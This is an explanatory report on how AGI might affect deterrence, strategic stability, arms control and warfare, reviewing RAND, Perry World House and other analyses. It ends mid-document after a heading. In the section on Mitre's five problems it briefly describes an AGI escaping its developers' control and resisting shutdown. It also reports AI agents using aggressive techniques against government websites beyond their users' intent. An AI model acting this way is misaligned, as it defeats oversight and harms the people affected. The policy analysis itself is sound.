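# Planning for AGI's Effects on International Security: Scenarios, and Whether to Adapt or Replace Existing Strategy

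## The question and the ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most valuable cognitive tasks at or above human level, across many fields and with some autonomy. Strategists disagree about how it would affect war, deterrence and the balance of power. They also disagree about whether existing theories, which earlier strategists developed for nuclear weapons and later extended to cyber conflict, would still be of much use. On 6 and 7 October 2025, experts on AI, international relations and national security met at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, to discuss this and other questions. Perry World House (2025) listed whether AGI would transform international politics as one of the main points of the meeting.

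According to Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, the conference's panel on AGI leaned towards the view that AGI will probably emerge gradually and will reinforce existing patterns of power and security more than it disrupts them. The panel did expect trouble from faster military decisions, propaganda and the temptation to strike first. But it saw a parallel with cyber warfare and with "network-centric warfare", the 1990s idea that linking sensors, commanders and weapons by computer would transform battle. The hype about AGI may similarly give way to politics and warfare as usual. The panel advised extensive scenario planning, which means preparing for several distinct, plausible futures, whereas forecasting estimates how likely one of them is. It also advised fitting AGI into existing strategic frameworks (the theory and doctrine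 that states use to understand threats, force and bargaining) instead of inventing new theories.

Henry and Shattuck summarise the discussion and attribute views to the panellists as a group, so a reader cannot tell how many of them held each view or how firmly. For the sentence about hype, they cite two earlier publications, including an essay that Michael Horowitz, the faculty director of Perry World House, wrote with Lauren Kahn. This doesn't make the panel wrong, but it does mean that the panel's conclusion is only as strong as the analogy it rests on.

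Perry World House also gave participants a short survey before they came. One question asked how long a company would take to develop something widely recognised as AGI, and the answers fell into three groups: two to three years, four to five years, and never. The two largest groups held 56 and 37.5 per cent of the answers, so at least one of these groups expected AGI within five years. Henry and Shattuck don't give the number of respondents, but nine and six answers out of sixteen would produce those shares. Answers from about sixteen conference guests are weak evidence of wider opinion, so the survey is best read as a sign that participants disagreed.

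The survey and the panel's view are compatible, because AGI could arrive gradually and still arrive soon. Discussion of timing has since become more urgent. In November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, for the defence news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might come as early as the following year, with AI speeding up research and perhaps starting the kind of runaway loop the panel did not expect.

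### What counts as AGI

Much of the disagreement over AGI's arrival is about what the term means. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each used their own definition in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but the volume's editors found that most of the definitions shared a core idea of a system that can do a general range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person, with a degree of autonomy. A system could meet that description and still fail at things a child can do. Miles Brundage, one of the contributors, forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027.

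Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, considers a much stricter definition, a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. He puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, though he grants that AI will beat people at many specific tasks. Brundage and Lindsay could therefore both be right about 2027. They also disagree about more than the definition, since Lindsay doubts that a machine can supply the goals, values and judgement that guide a military decision. But a defence ministry that adopts the looser definition has to plan for AGI within the service life of the ships it is now ordering, whereas it could leave AGI out of the plan under the stricter one.

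Events in 2026 made the ambiguity harder to ignore. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Even a single test can leave room for argument. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software around it and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told an interviewer in 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term".

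The ability to self-improve matters more to strategists than any other ingredient of AGI, but the common core above omits it. Henry and Shattuck include it, defining AGI as a model that matches or outperforms human experts across a broad range of tasks and can also improve itself. AI that only does experts' work would change an army about as fast as the army could absorb it. If the AI could also improve itself, it might widen its owner's lead while rivals were still working out what had happened. Readers who have self-improving AI in mind will therefore find the panel's gradualism complacent, while others will find it sensible.

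Governments may never get a clear signal that AGI exists. Mitre and Predd, who lead work on the subject at RAND, an American research organisation, call the threshold "potentially unknowable" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. They do not claim to know when AI will match or exceed human abilities, but they accept it as a technically credible possibility because they think assuming otherwise would leave the United States with no ideas ready if it happened.

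### Deterrence, stability, attack and defence

The theories in dispute rest on a handful of concepts, most of which come from the nuclear age.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by persuading a rival that it is not worth making. A state can do this by denial, which makes the attack look futile. If it hardens and hides the data centres where it trains AI, and spreads the work so that losing one site would not stop it, a rival has less reason to bomb them. A state can also deter by punishment, which means threatening to retaliate with more harm than the attack is worth to the rival. A nuclear power does this when it threatens to destroy an attacker's cities if its own are destroyed. To punish an attack, a state must know who carried it out. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller observes that a large missile strike on an AGI project would be obvious,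 while a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might stay covert.

Nuclear punishment also requires second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The standard example is the missile submarine, because an attacker may know the position of every silo and airfield but not of a few submarines. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay in a personal newsletter, Pimpale divides the attacker's problem into finding those submarines and hitting everything else before the defender can launch. An attacker that accomplishes only one of these tasks risks retaliation.

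Strategic stability means that no state sees an advantage in striking first or in rushing to build arms. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. Such defences can undermine stability. A side that could shield itself from retaliation might be tempted to start a war, and the other side, fearing this, would build more missiles or fire early. Stability therefore depends on what leaders believe about each other's weapons as well as on the weapons themselves.

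The offence-defence balance describes how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. It shifts as each side adapts. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the example of Ukraine, where drones became increasingly important and both armies responded with jamming equipment and netting. An innovation that favours the attacker can lose much of its value by the next season. Nobody knows whether AGI would speed up innovations and countermeasures equally, or only one of them.

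### Five problems for a government

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd set out five national security problems that AGI might bring, and the next month Mitre took the list to a subcommittee of the US Senate. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, opened with a question for the senators. What would the government do if an AI laboratory announced that its next model could supply, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones? The five problems are these:

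1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give its owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack on an enemy's networks so thorough that the enemy cannot strike back in kind.
2. Shifts in the balance of power. Without any single decisive weapon, AGI in wide use could still change which armies win, by favouring those that hide over those that search, mass over precision, or dispersed command over central command (or the reverse in each case). Mitre draws on the history of military innovation to suggest that adopting a technology well counts for more than inventing it first.
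3. Weapons of mass destruction in nonexperts' hands. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step to people who could not otherwise build such a weapon, or write dangerous malware. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it, but he thinks that the practical barriers are falling too.
4. Artificial entities with agency. An AGI might slip out of its developers' control, act across computer networks on its own account, and in the extreme case resist being turned off.
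5. Instability. States and companies racing towards AGI might stumble into the conflict they hoped to deter, and a mistaken belief about a rival's progress could do as much damage as the progress itself.

Mitre attaches no probabilities to these. He offered the list as a rubric for checking whether a defence strategy accounts for AGI. It works for that purpose, but it is not evidence that any of the five will happen. The fourth has moved furthest from speculation since he spoke. CBS News mentions a 2026 finding by the research laboratory Transluce that AI agents had targeted US government websites with "aggressive techniques" to get at publicly available data. The agents pursued an assigned goal by means that their users had probably not thought to forbid, though this is still far from being an independent actor on the world stage.

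Progress on one problem could also make another worse, as Mitre stressed in remarks summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). A government that rushes to develop a wonder weapon before its rival does adds to the instability described in the fifth problem. If it keeps its best models from nonexperts, it may slow the wide adoption that is central to the second problem.

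### Three positions and four questions

Strategists have taken three broad positions on what AGI means for existing strategy. Some would extend existing theory because they think nuclear deterrence and the lessons of cyber conflict still hold but need amending for AGI. Others, including Weisiger and Lindsay, expect war and politics to stay much the same, with AGI as one more technology that militaries adopt unevenly and oversell. A third group wants new theory. Zweibelson (2026) argues that conventional frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues for entirely new protections alongside repairs to the old ones.

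The Perry World House panel understandably combined the first two positions, but someone can hold one without the other. A strategist might believe that AGI will transform armies beyond recognition and also that deterrence theory, suitably applied, will explain how those armies behave. In practice, the camps differ in how they answer four questions.

One question is whether AGI could defeat nuclear retaliation. The conference was firmer on this than on anything else. Henry and Shattuck write that deterrence was hotly debated, but that the consensus was that AI is unlikely to eliminate the ability to launch a second strike or to make total victory suddenly possible. If one nuclear power could disarm another and survive, the main assumption behind more than seventy years of strategy would fail, and the case for new theory would be very strong.

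Another question is whether the experience of cyber conflict still applies. Cyberattacks have cost their victims a lot of money and sometimes done real harm, but, as Weisiger notes, none has disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had strong reasons to try. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to develop as earlier information technologies did. Mitre's million programmers are the obvious reason to doubt that past experience applies, since humans carried out the attacks so far and there were never a million attackers that skilled.

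*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, focuses on the gap between rivals rather than on when either crosses some threshold. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI well beyond human level.) If China's systems always stay nearly as good as America's, being a week behind matters little. But a small lead could grow quickly once one side automates AI research. When the panel says "gradually," it assumes that this won't happen, or that it will happen slowly enough for rivals to keep up.

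The last question concerns preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. At the conference, the AGI panel kept the logic of striking first on its list of concerns, but participants in general thought such strikes on data centres unlikely and worried more about cyberattacks and other hostile acts short of open war. Both views may be right, because the decision would belong to leaders who might be badly informed. Mueller argues that even if a disarming strike with AGI is technically infeasible, a government might still attack to prevent one if it believed its rival was about to succeed.

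## The case for extending existing strategy

Deterrence theory describes how leaders decide whether an attack would be worth the losses and risks, given what they believe about the other side. Bargaining theory explains why states fight even though war destroys things both sides value, which means there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer. They may fail to reach one because they misjudge each other's strength, or because one may doubt that a rising rival will keep its promises once it has grown stronger. Neither theory depends on a particular weapon. When ballistic missiles cut the warning of an attack from hours to minutes, strategists put the new figure into the same calculation. Those who would extend existing theory expect to do the same with AGI. It might change how much a state could gain by attacking, how likely it would be to succeed and how much it feared waiting, but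 leaders would still be weighing gains against risks.

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller identifies two things that would have to happen for the AI race to cause a war. Leaders would need a new motive for using force, such as the fear of falling permanently behind. They would also have to decide that attacking was worth the risks, which means deterrence would have to fail. Mueller thinks discussions of AI and stability often concentrate on the motive. States have always had plenty of reasons to dislike each other, yet wars between them are rare. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous.

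Mueller writes no equation, but a simplified one shows what it means to keep the logic and change the values. A state attacks if

*pG − C − aH > S*

where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *G* is what success is worth, *C* is the cost of mounting the attack, *a* is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, *H* is the harm that retaliation would do, and *S* is the value of leaving the rival alone. All of these are the attacker's own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is considering a missile strike on a rival's data centres. It sees an even chance of success, values success at 100 and puts the cost at 5. It also sees an 80 per cent chance of retaliation that would do 100 worth of harm. The strike is then worth 50 − 5 − 80, or −35. If the government can live with the status quo (*S* = 0), it holds back. If it expects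 to lose the AGI race and values that outcome at −50, the same strike looks like the lesser evil.

RAND has published more serious versions of this exercise, which use established tools to study a new competition. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions, using game theory because it helped strategists think about nuclear weapons in their early years. In another RAND model, a state weighs the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks when deciding whether to speed up its AGI programme.

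### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres and power supplies as possible targets of an attack on an AGI project, along with the models themselves and the people who build or finance them. The attacker might use missiles, malware, sabotage, assassination or threats. Nearly all of these methods are familiar from past efforts to stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons, which is a point in favour of extending existing strategy. Mueller's three approaches to averting such an attack also closely resemble ideas in older deterrence theory.

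One approach, "protect and preempt", relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which applies well to AGI. A state can harden and hide its data centres, intercept attacks, and keep spare capacity in allied countries. But hardening a data centre against a missile is very different from securing software against a hacker or protecting an engineer from bribery. An attacker will look for whatever the defender has neglected, so partial protection may be worth little. The defender must also spend money and accept slower research in advance, and a government that badly wants to reach AGI first will resent the delay most.

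Denial also works less well against cheap attacks. A failed invasion is still expensive, whereas a hacker can fail every week and try again, so poor odds may not discourage anyone. The "preempt" half of the approach involves destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. Between the United States and China, this would risk starting the war the policy was meant to prevent.

A state can instead "threaten and respond". The United States already pays for armed forces that are meant to deter China, so relying on them may cost less than protecting every target. The logic of nuclear deterrence applies almost unchanged to large attacks. Crippling the American AI industry with missiles would take a major assault, and even a small chance of nuclear retaliation would make most leaders hesitate. Limited attacks are harder to deter. If the victim threatens to damage the attacker's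 AI industry in return, a state that is losing the race may happily accept the exchange. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take a queen. Threatening something worse might deter the attacker, but it may not believe that the victim would escalate over a limited attack. Announcing a red line makes a threat more believable, but the rival also learns how far it can safely go.

The threat of punishment deters least when the victim can't tell who attacked. If the government in the example above used covert sabotage to delay the rival's project instead of a missile strike, success would be worth only 40, but the operation would cost 1 and carry a 5 per cent chance of discovery and retaliation. With the punishment still at 100, the sabotage is worth 20 − 1 − 5, or 14, so the government that held back from the strike goes ahead. Doubling the punishment only reduces the value to 9. Raising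 the chance of retaliation to 50 per cent would make the sabotage not worth attempting, as would better protection that cut the chance of success from 50 to 10 per cent. This helps explain why Mueller considers the ability to trace covert attacks unequivocally desirable.

He also offers some reassurance that attacks small enough to deny may not achieve much. This has probably been true of most sabotage, but it is less certain for AI. If an intruder could corrupt a model's training without anyone noticing for months, a deniable attack might set a project back as far as a bombing raid would. The victim might not even realise it had been attacked. James Fearon, whose chapter in the same volume argues that AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence, notes that a military whose systems fail may not know whether to blame an enemy or itself.

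Mueller's remaining approach, "reassure and reward", raises the value of not attacking. He cites Japan in 1941 as a warning, because its leaders were desperate enough about their position to start a disastrous war. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race would feel similarly. The United States could make that prospect less frightening by allowing joint development and technology exchange between firms, or by being more transparent about its own projects. A more radical option is to leave American AI infrastructure deliberately open to attack. This resembles the thinking behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rival states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. Mueller points out that the superpowers became vulnerable to each other's missiles mainly because physics made defence difficult, not by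 choice. Deliberately making the American AI industry vulnerable would be hard because it is large, has a lot of redundancy and belongs mostly to private firms.

States have always struggled to make reassuring promises credible, and AGI might make this harder. Rivals judge a state by its actions and remember what fits their suspicions, so a country racing to build AGI will struggle to look harmless. Benefits tend to work best when they continue only as long as both sides keep to the bargain, but a government that expects to become overwhelmingly powerful can't easily convince a rival that it will still do so afterwards. It is also unclear what would compensate a great power for coming permanently second. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr still prefers reassurance to threats of preventive war, and proposes an approach based on mutual restraint, assurance and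 resilience.

In practice, governments would combine these approaches, but some of them conflict. A state cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion while improving its ability to attack. The military forces that make punishment credible also look threatening. According to Mueller, resilience mostly avoids these conflicts, since spare capacity and backup power give a rival little to fear.

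### Riding out the transition

Resilience is central to *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which RAND published on 27 April 2026. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about an all-out race in which each state expects whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. They take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond.

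Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, which may change quickly. They intend this to deter conflict and keep American technological progress from being disrupted. The strategy puts avoiding disaster first, whatever course the technology takes, and is not designed to win the AI race or slow it down. It is also meant to leave leaders with as many long-term options as possible. A government could therefore adopt it without first deciding when AGI will arrive.

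The comparison with nuclear forces is imperfect because a nuclear force can still deter if only a few submarines survive, while an AI project that loses most of its data centres may fall years behind. Falling behind matters less if the aim is to avoid disaster rather than to win, which may be why Frelinger and Mueller separate the two. But the strategy makes sense only if a country can survive being behind for a while, and no amount of resilience would help much against a rival whose first AGI-enabled attack was decisive.

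Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a similar recommendation on economic grounds. He expects damaging AI accidents to become common as companies and governments attach autonomous systems to already complicated infrastructure. The winner would be the country that accumulates the most benefit, net of damage, so a country that adopted AGI late but handled accidents well could overtake one that adopted it first. Jackson's futures are hypothetical, and his argument depends on the benefits arriving gradually. If they did, resilience would be worthwhile even if no one ever attacked.

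### Arms control and the "dead zone"

Arms control is much harder to extend to AI than deterrence. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Whether a technology falls into this zone depends on how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it is embedded in the economy and the armed forces.

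Warships and military aircraft are relatively easy to recognise, so a rival can monitor them without learning too much else. Nuclear technology is harder to judge from outside, because a civilian programme can hide a weapons programme, but it has few other uses, so an inspector who visits a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks or its financial system. AI is both hard to judge from outside and widely used. The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and to find out which, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. This would reveal commercial secrets and perhaps military weaknesses. Two states that would both gain from restraint may therefore prefer an arms race to an inspection. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which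 inspects nuclear facilities.

The argument is a good example of how old theory can be extended to AI without copying old policy. Vaynman and Volpe developed it by comparing the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years. The reasoning that explains why states accepted nuclear inspectors also implies that they would turn AI inspectors away.

They next consider the weapons that will contain AI. Some earlier technologies, such as the internal combustion engine and stealth, made military equipment easier to distinguish from civilian equipment, while computing made it harder. AI will probably also make it harder if governments do nothing. For example, a warship without a crew needs no crew quarters, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could pass for an ordinary one. But policy can also make military equipment easier to distinguish. In the 1960s the United States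 and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles to remote underground silos to protect them, while the space programmes kept their liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to carry heavier loads. Neither decision had anything to do with arms control, but together they made missiles easy to tell from space rockets.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to draw such lines on purpose. Members would agree to build military AI differently from civilian AI. They might give it a cryptographic watermark, run it on special chips or isolated networks, and require it to make decisions that people can audit. The cartel would check for these features, and would supply advanced military AI and security guarantees only to countries that adopted the rules. Its model is the Nuclear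 Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states that imposes conditions on buyers of nuclear technology. One dominant state couldn't run the system alone, because AI has few choke points. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, for example, have kept producing competitive models despite American restrictions on chips. Two states wouldn't be enough either, because several others have significant capabilities and private companies make many of the decisions.

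The companies would need a reason to accept limits on their own products. Vaynman and Volpe find three in earlier schemes:

- Certified goods can sell for more, as wood approved by the Forest Stewardship Council does.
- Staying out can be expensive. The American chemical industry faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it was excluded from the markets regulated under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
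- Governments can do things that companies can't. In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, the customs services of 86 countries share information and enforce the rules.

Governments buy a lot of AI, so similar incentives could work again. It is harder to see how the cartel would catch violators, because a state that wanted to hide a weapon would leave the watermark off its system. Vaynman and Volpe's best reply is the case of Iran, which had more trouble concealing its nuclear work because it had already accepted safeguards. Similarly, an unmarked system found inside a weapon would prove a violation without anyone having to examine how the model worked. But someone would still have to find the system, so part of the inspection problem remains. The lack of choke points is also a problem, because an AI cartel may have less to withhold than nuclear suppliers, who controlled equipment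 that was hard to get elsewhere.

Vaynman and Volpe say their proposed cartel would fail if the first state to reach AGI gained a massive ability to eliminate its rivals, if secretly disguising military technology brought large or lasting rewards, or if the rules forced companies to reveal damaging information. They expect the leading powers to reach major milestones at about the same time and most breakthroughs to be public. The cartel is therefore a plan for a gradual transition. In a sudden one, the temptation to cheat would be greatest when the agreement was most needed.

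### AGI as an information technology

Dumbacher is also sceptical of treaties, but for a different reason. She classifies AGI as a "non-kinetic" information technology, meaning one that has no physical effect until somebody connects it to hardware such as a pipeline or a fighter jet. Arms control has historically relied on tests, quantities or uses that outsiders can see. Nobody can count an algorithm from a satellite. Dumbacher compares how states have governed the two kinds of technology:

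| Technology | Dumbacher's category | International controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Non-kinetic | UN expert reports, confidence-building measures |
| Electromagnetic spectrum | Non-kinetic | International Telecommunication Union, spectrum regulations |
| Automation | Non-kinetic | None |
| Aviation | Kinetic | Chicago Convention, International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Chemical compounds | Kinetic | Geneva Protocol, Chemical Weapons Convention and its enforcement body |
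| Biological compounds | Kinetic | Geneva Protocol, Biological Weapons Convention (limited enforcement) |
| Spaceflight | Kinetic | Outer Space Treaty, satellite registration |
| Nuclear fission | Kinetic | Non-Proliferation Treaty, bilateral arms control |
| Autonomy | Kinetic | Political declaration on responsible military use of AI |

She concludes that AGI will probably lead to norms and voluntary measures, because leaders feel little urgency to restrain themselves when harms are hard to see. She accepts that AGI could cause strategic surprise, but only if its applications are both transparent and integrated into military capabilities. The most serious effects would come through information. A convincing fake might reach a president's staff, or AI in a nuclear early-warning system might pass false data up the chain of command. AGI could also weaken existing agreements, for example by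 altering the evidence that chemical weapons inspectors rely on.

The pattern in the table is real, but whether a technology is kinetic explains less of it than Dumbacher suggests. Autonomy counts as kinetic even though it is largely software, and it has only a political declaration. Biological weapons are physical, but the ban on them is weakly enforced. The rules for radio frequencies do bind the union's members, probably because a country that ignores them suffers interference too. Whether states can observe a technology and whether they gain from following a shared rule seem to matter more than whether it is kinetic. Nine cases are too few to show what would happen with a tenth, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who expects an AGI treaty soon.

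### What could prove the theory wrong?

An obvious objection to extension is that it can explain any outcome and therefore predicts nothing. An analyst can say that a state attacked its rival's data centres because its leaders feared losing the race, or that it didn't attack because they feared retaliation. In the inequality above, the analyst can always adjust *S* or *H* after the event to fit what happened.

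The complaint is fair when aimed at the general claim that leaders weigh costs and benefits, which gives a defence ministry no guidance on whether to buy missile defences or backup generators. But the more specific versions make predictions that could be wrong. Mueller expects wars between great powers to remain the easiest conflicts to deter, and small or deniable attacks to be harder. If rivals began openly bombing each other's data centres while avoiding sabotage, that would count against his view. Vaynman and Volpe's conditions could also turn out to be wrong. The remedy is to estimate leaders' beliefs before a crisis, from evidence such as spending and official statements, and then check whether they act as the theory predicts. The models from Root and from RAND can help only if their users do this, because a perceived benefit inferred from the behaviour it is meant to explain can't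 be used to test that explanation.

Deterrence also requires an actor that can be deterred. Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI would take control of military forces on a large scale and start a war by itself, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term. Deterrence theory might help in that case too, but only if people knew what the system valued and whether it would respond to a threat. Extending the theory that far would take more than updating the values of its existing variables.

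### Choosing an analogy

A strategist who extends existing theory must choose which past experience to draw on, and that choice can determine the conclusion. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb, but questions how useful the comparison is. Someone who starts from the bomb will look for a decisive weapon, a monopoly and a treaty. Cyber conflict suggests constant low-level trouble and weak norms. Electricity, the comparison Vaynman and Volpe favour, suggests a technology that spreads everywhere and improves almost every weapon, so controlling it makes little sense.

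Metaphors for the competition itself can also steer policy. According to RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, national security circles see a sprint towards a single AGI capability, to be decided within a few years. The paper favours the image of a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. A government that believes in the sprint will spend heavily on data centres and perhaps worry less about safety, while one that believes in the marathon will put more into adoption. Jackson adds that the runners carry buckets of stones, which represent the harm from accidents. He also compares AI risk to fire, which can start small and spread through someone else's carelessness, and this makes resilience seem the natural policy. There are better reasons for these views than the metaphors, but readers can easily accept a metaphor without examining them.

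Planners need analogies because nobody has direct experience of AGI, but it is better to borrow one property at a time and check that AGI shares it. Vaynman and Volpe mostly work this way. They reject the nuclear comparison for inspections, because AI is too deeply embedded in everything else, but keep it for the suppliers' club, because a few leading producers could again coordinate their rules. An AI club may be weaker, though, because nuclear suppliers controlled scarce goods and AI producers may not. Governments also can't use the history of bombs, computer networks and power grids to predict how long a lead in self-improving AI would last, because none of these technologies designed its own successors.

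## The case that war will stay much as it was

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AGI would help an army less than most people expect, though he doesn't claim to know whether it is coming. He grants that AGI might make both better and faster decisions than human commanders. But the enemy would adapt, and winning battles often isn't enough to achieve a war's aims.

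### Better decisions

Competent opponents avoid being predictable. One way to do this is to choose at random between several moves, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose an attacker can advance by a northern or a southern road, and the defender has enough reserves to block only one. If the defender tosses a coin to decide which, and the reserves stop any attack they meet, the attacker gets through half the time, however intelligent it is, because it can't predict the toss. This is why Weisiger thinks even a perfect intelligence would lose fairly often.

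The example works only if the defender can keep the result of the toss secret and there are only two roads. An attacker with better sensors might see where the reserves went, and a cleverer one might find a third road. So the argument applies to what AGI could gain from playing a known game well, but not from learning more or changing the game. Weisiger also sees a risk for the attacker. Today's AI solves hard problems and then fails at basic ones, and an enemy could look for similar blind spots in a military AGI, especially a new one.

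Weisiger's main historical case is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come and sent it through the Ardennes while they poured troops into the Low Countries. If French and British generals had noticed sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army and encircled it. Weisiger says AGI might have identified this plan as the best gamble available, but it would still have been a gamble. That is true, but France, a great power with a large modern army, still collapsed in six weeks. The case shows that decisive victories are risky but possible. A government that thought AGI had raised its odds of winning from one in three to two in three might well take the chance.

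An attacker's odds are worse against a defender who is ready. Modern firepower destroys troops who gather in one place, so armies spread out, hide, combine different kinds of weapon and give up ground to gain time. An AGI that could simulate the whole battlefield might find the way through such a defence with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects even those losses to be heavy. He thinks advanced AI could eventually make well-supplied defences even harder to break.

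### Faster decisions

Speed looks more promising for the attacker. AGI could direct swarms of drones that overwhelm a local defence, or watch the battlefield so closely that the enemy cannot hide. Weisiger accepts that this might undo the advantages of a prepared defence, but only until the enemy found countermeasures, as both armies in Ukraine did with jammers and netting. Each side would also target the other's most damaging systems first, and between well-armed opponents few of these would survive for long. An army that fought with AGI would therefore use up equipment quickly, and its factories' output would limit what it could do.

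All this assumes that a country can respond to its enemy's new weapons and methods before it is defeated. Ukraine and Russia have had years to copy and counter each other's innovations. France might also have learned from its mistakes in 1940, but it fell before it could apply the lessons.

Weisiger expects AGI to help most against armies that are already outmatched, such as Iraq's in 2003. It would help less against an advanced military without AGI, partly because AI well short of AGI provides much of the benefit of speed.

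Even a decisive victory might not bring political control. The United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan or Iraq, and not for lack of military power. Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda would have solved the problem, because even a very well-made message won't persuade people to act against their core interests. If people suspected that an AGI was writing the conciliatory messages, they might resist harder. This is a good argument about occupying a country, but it has less force when a state only wants to sink a rival's fleet or wreck its arms industry, since neither requires anyone's consent.

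If Weisiger is right, the first country to use AGI in war would gain only a limited advantage. Governments would have little reason to rush, hide their progress or attack a rival that was ahead. The danger would come from leaders who believed the advantage would be much larger.

### The revolution of the 1990s

Earlier predictions of transformed warfare give some support to this scepticism. In the 1990s many American officials expected a revolution in military affairs, a change in technology, organisation and doctrine that makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. Soviet theorists worried about American precision weapons had developed the idea, and Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, took it up. It seemed to fit the Gulf War of 1991, in which precision weapons and satellites helped rout the Iraqi army.

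War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) recalls that Admiral Bill Owens predicted American commanders would see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". Another military leader promised that in the first quarter of the twenty-first century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. In 1998 Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka argued for network-centric warfare, saying that linked forces would act so quickly that the enemy would run out of options.

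Some of this came true. In 2003 the United States and its allies took Baghdad in three weeks with a much smaller force than in 1991. But commanders never got the complete picture. The political scientist Stephen Biddle studied Operation Anaconda, a battle in a small Afghan valley in March 2002, and found that intensive surveillance had located fewer than half of al-Qaeda's positions before American troops ran into them. After Baghdad fell, insurgents in Iraq hid among civilians, where sensors designed to find tanks were of little use.

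Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) explains why better weapons often achieve less than expected. He argues that outcomes depend heavily on force employment, meaning how an army uses the troops and weapons it has. By 1918 armies had learned to survive heavy firepower by combining cover, dispersion, suppressing fire and small units that could move independently, backed by deep defences and reserves. This "modern system", as Biddle calls it, is hard to learn, and armies that master it are much less exposed to new weapons than armies that don't. In the 1991 Gulf War, American technology was so lethal partly because the Iraqis made mistakes that left them exposed to it.

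Biddle made a similar argument about Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches* (2023). Both sides had drones and precision weapons throughout, yet some attacks broke through quickly while others stalled. Ukraine advanced fast near Kharkiv in 2022, where the Russian defence was thin, and slowly against deep, prepared positions. If the weapons were much the same, they can't explain the difference. He also found that tank loss rates in Ukraine were comparable to those in the world wars. Drones have become far more important since he wrote, so his account doesn't fully describe the war in 2026, but analysts can still use his method to test whether the same drones produce different results against different defenders.

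CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that the concept of a military revolution is still useful for judging what AI might do. Some readers think the 1990s proved the concept empty, which CSET calls a misreading. People who predicted a military revolution in the 1990s were right that precision would matter, but wrong to expect it to eliminate uncertainty and perhaps wrong to expect it to remain an American advantage.

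### Why armies absorb technology slowly

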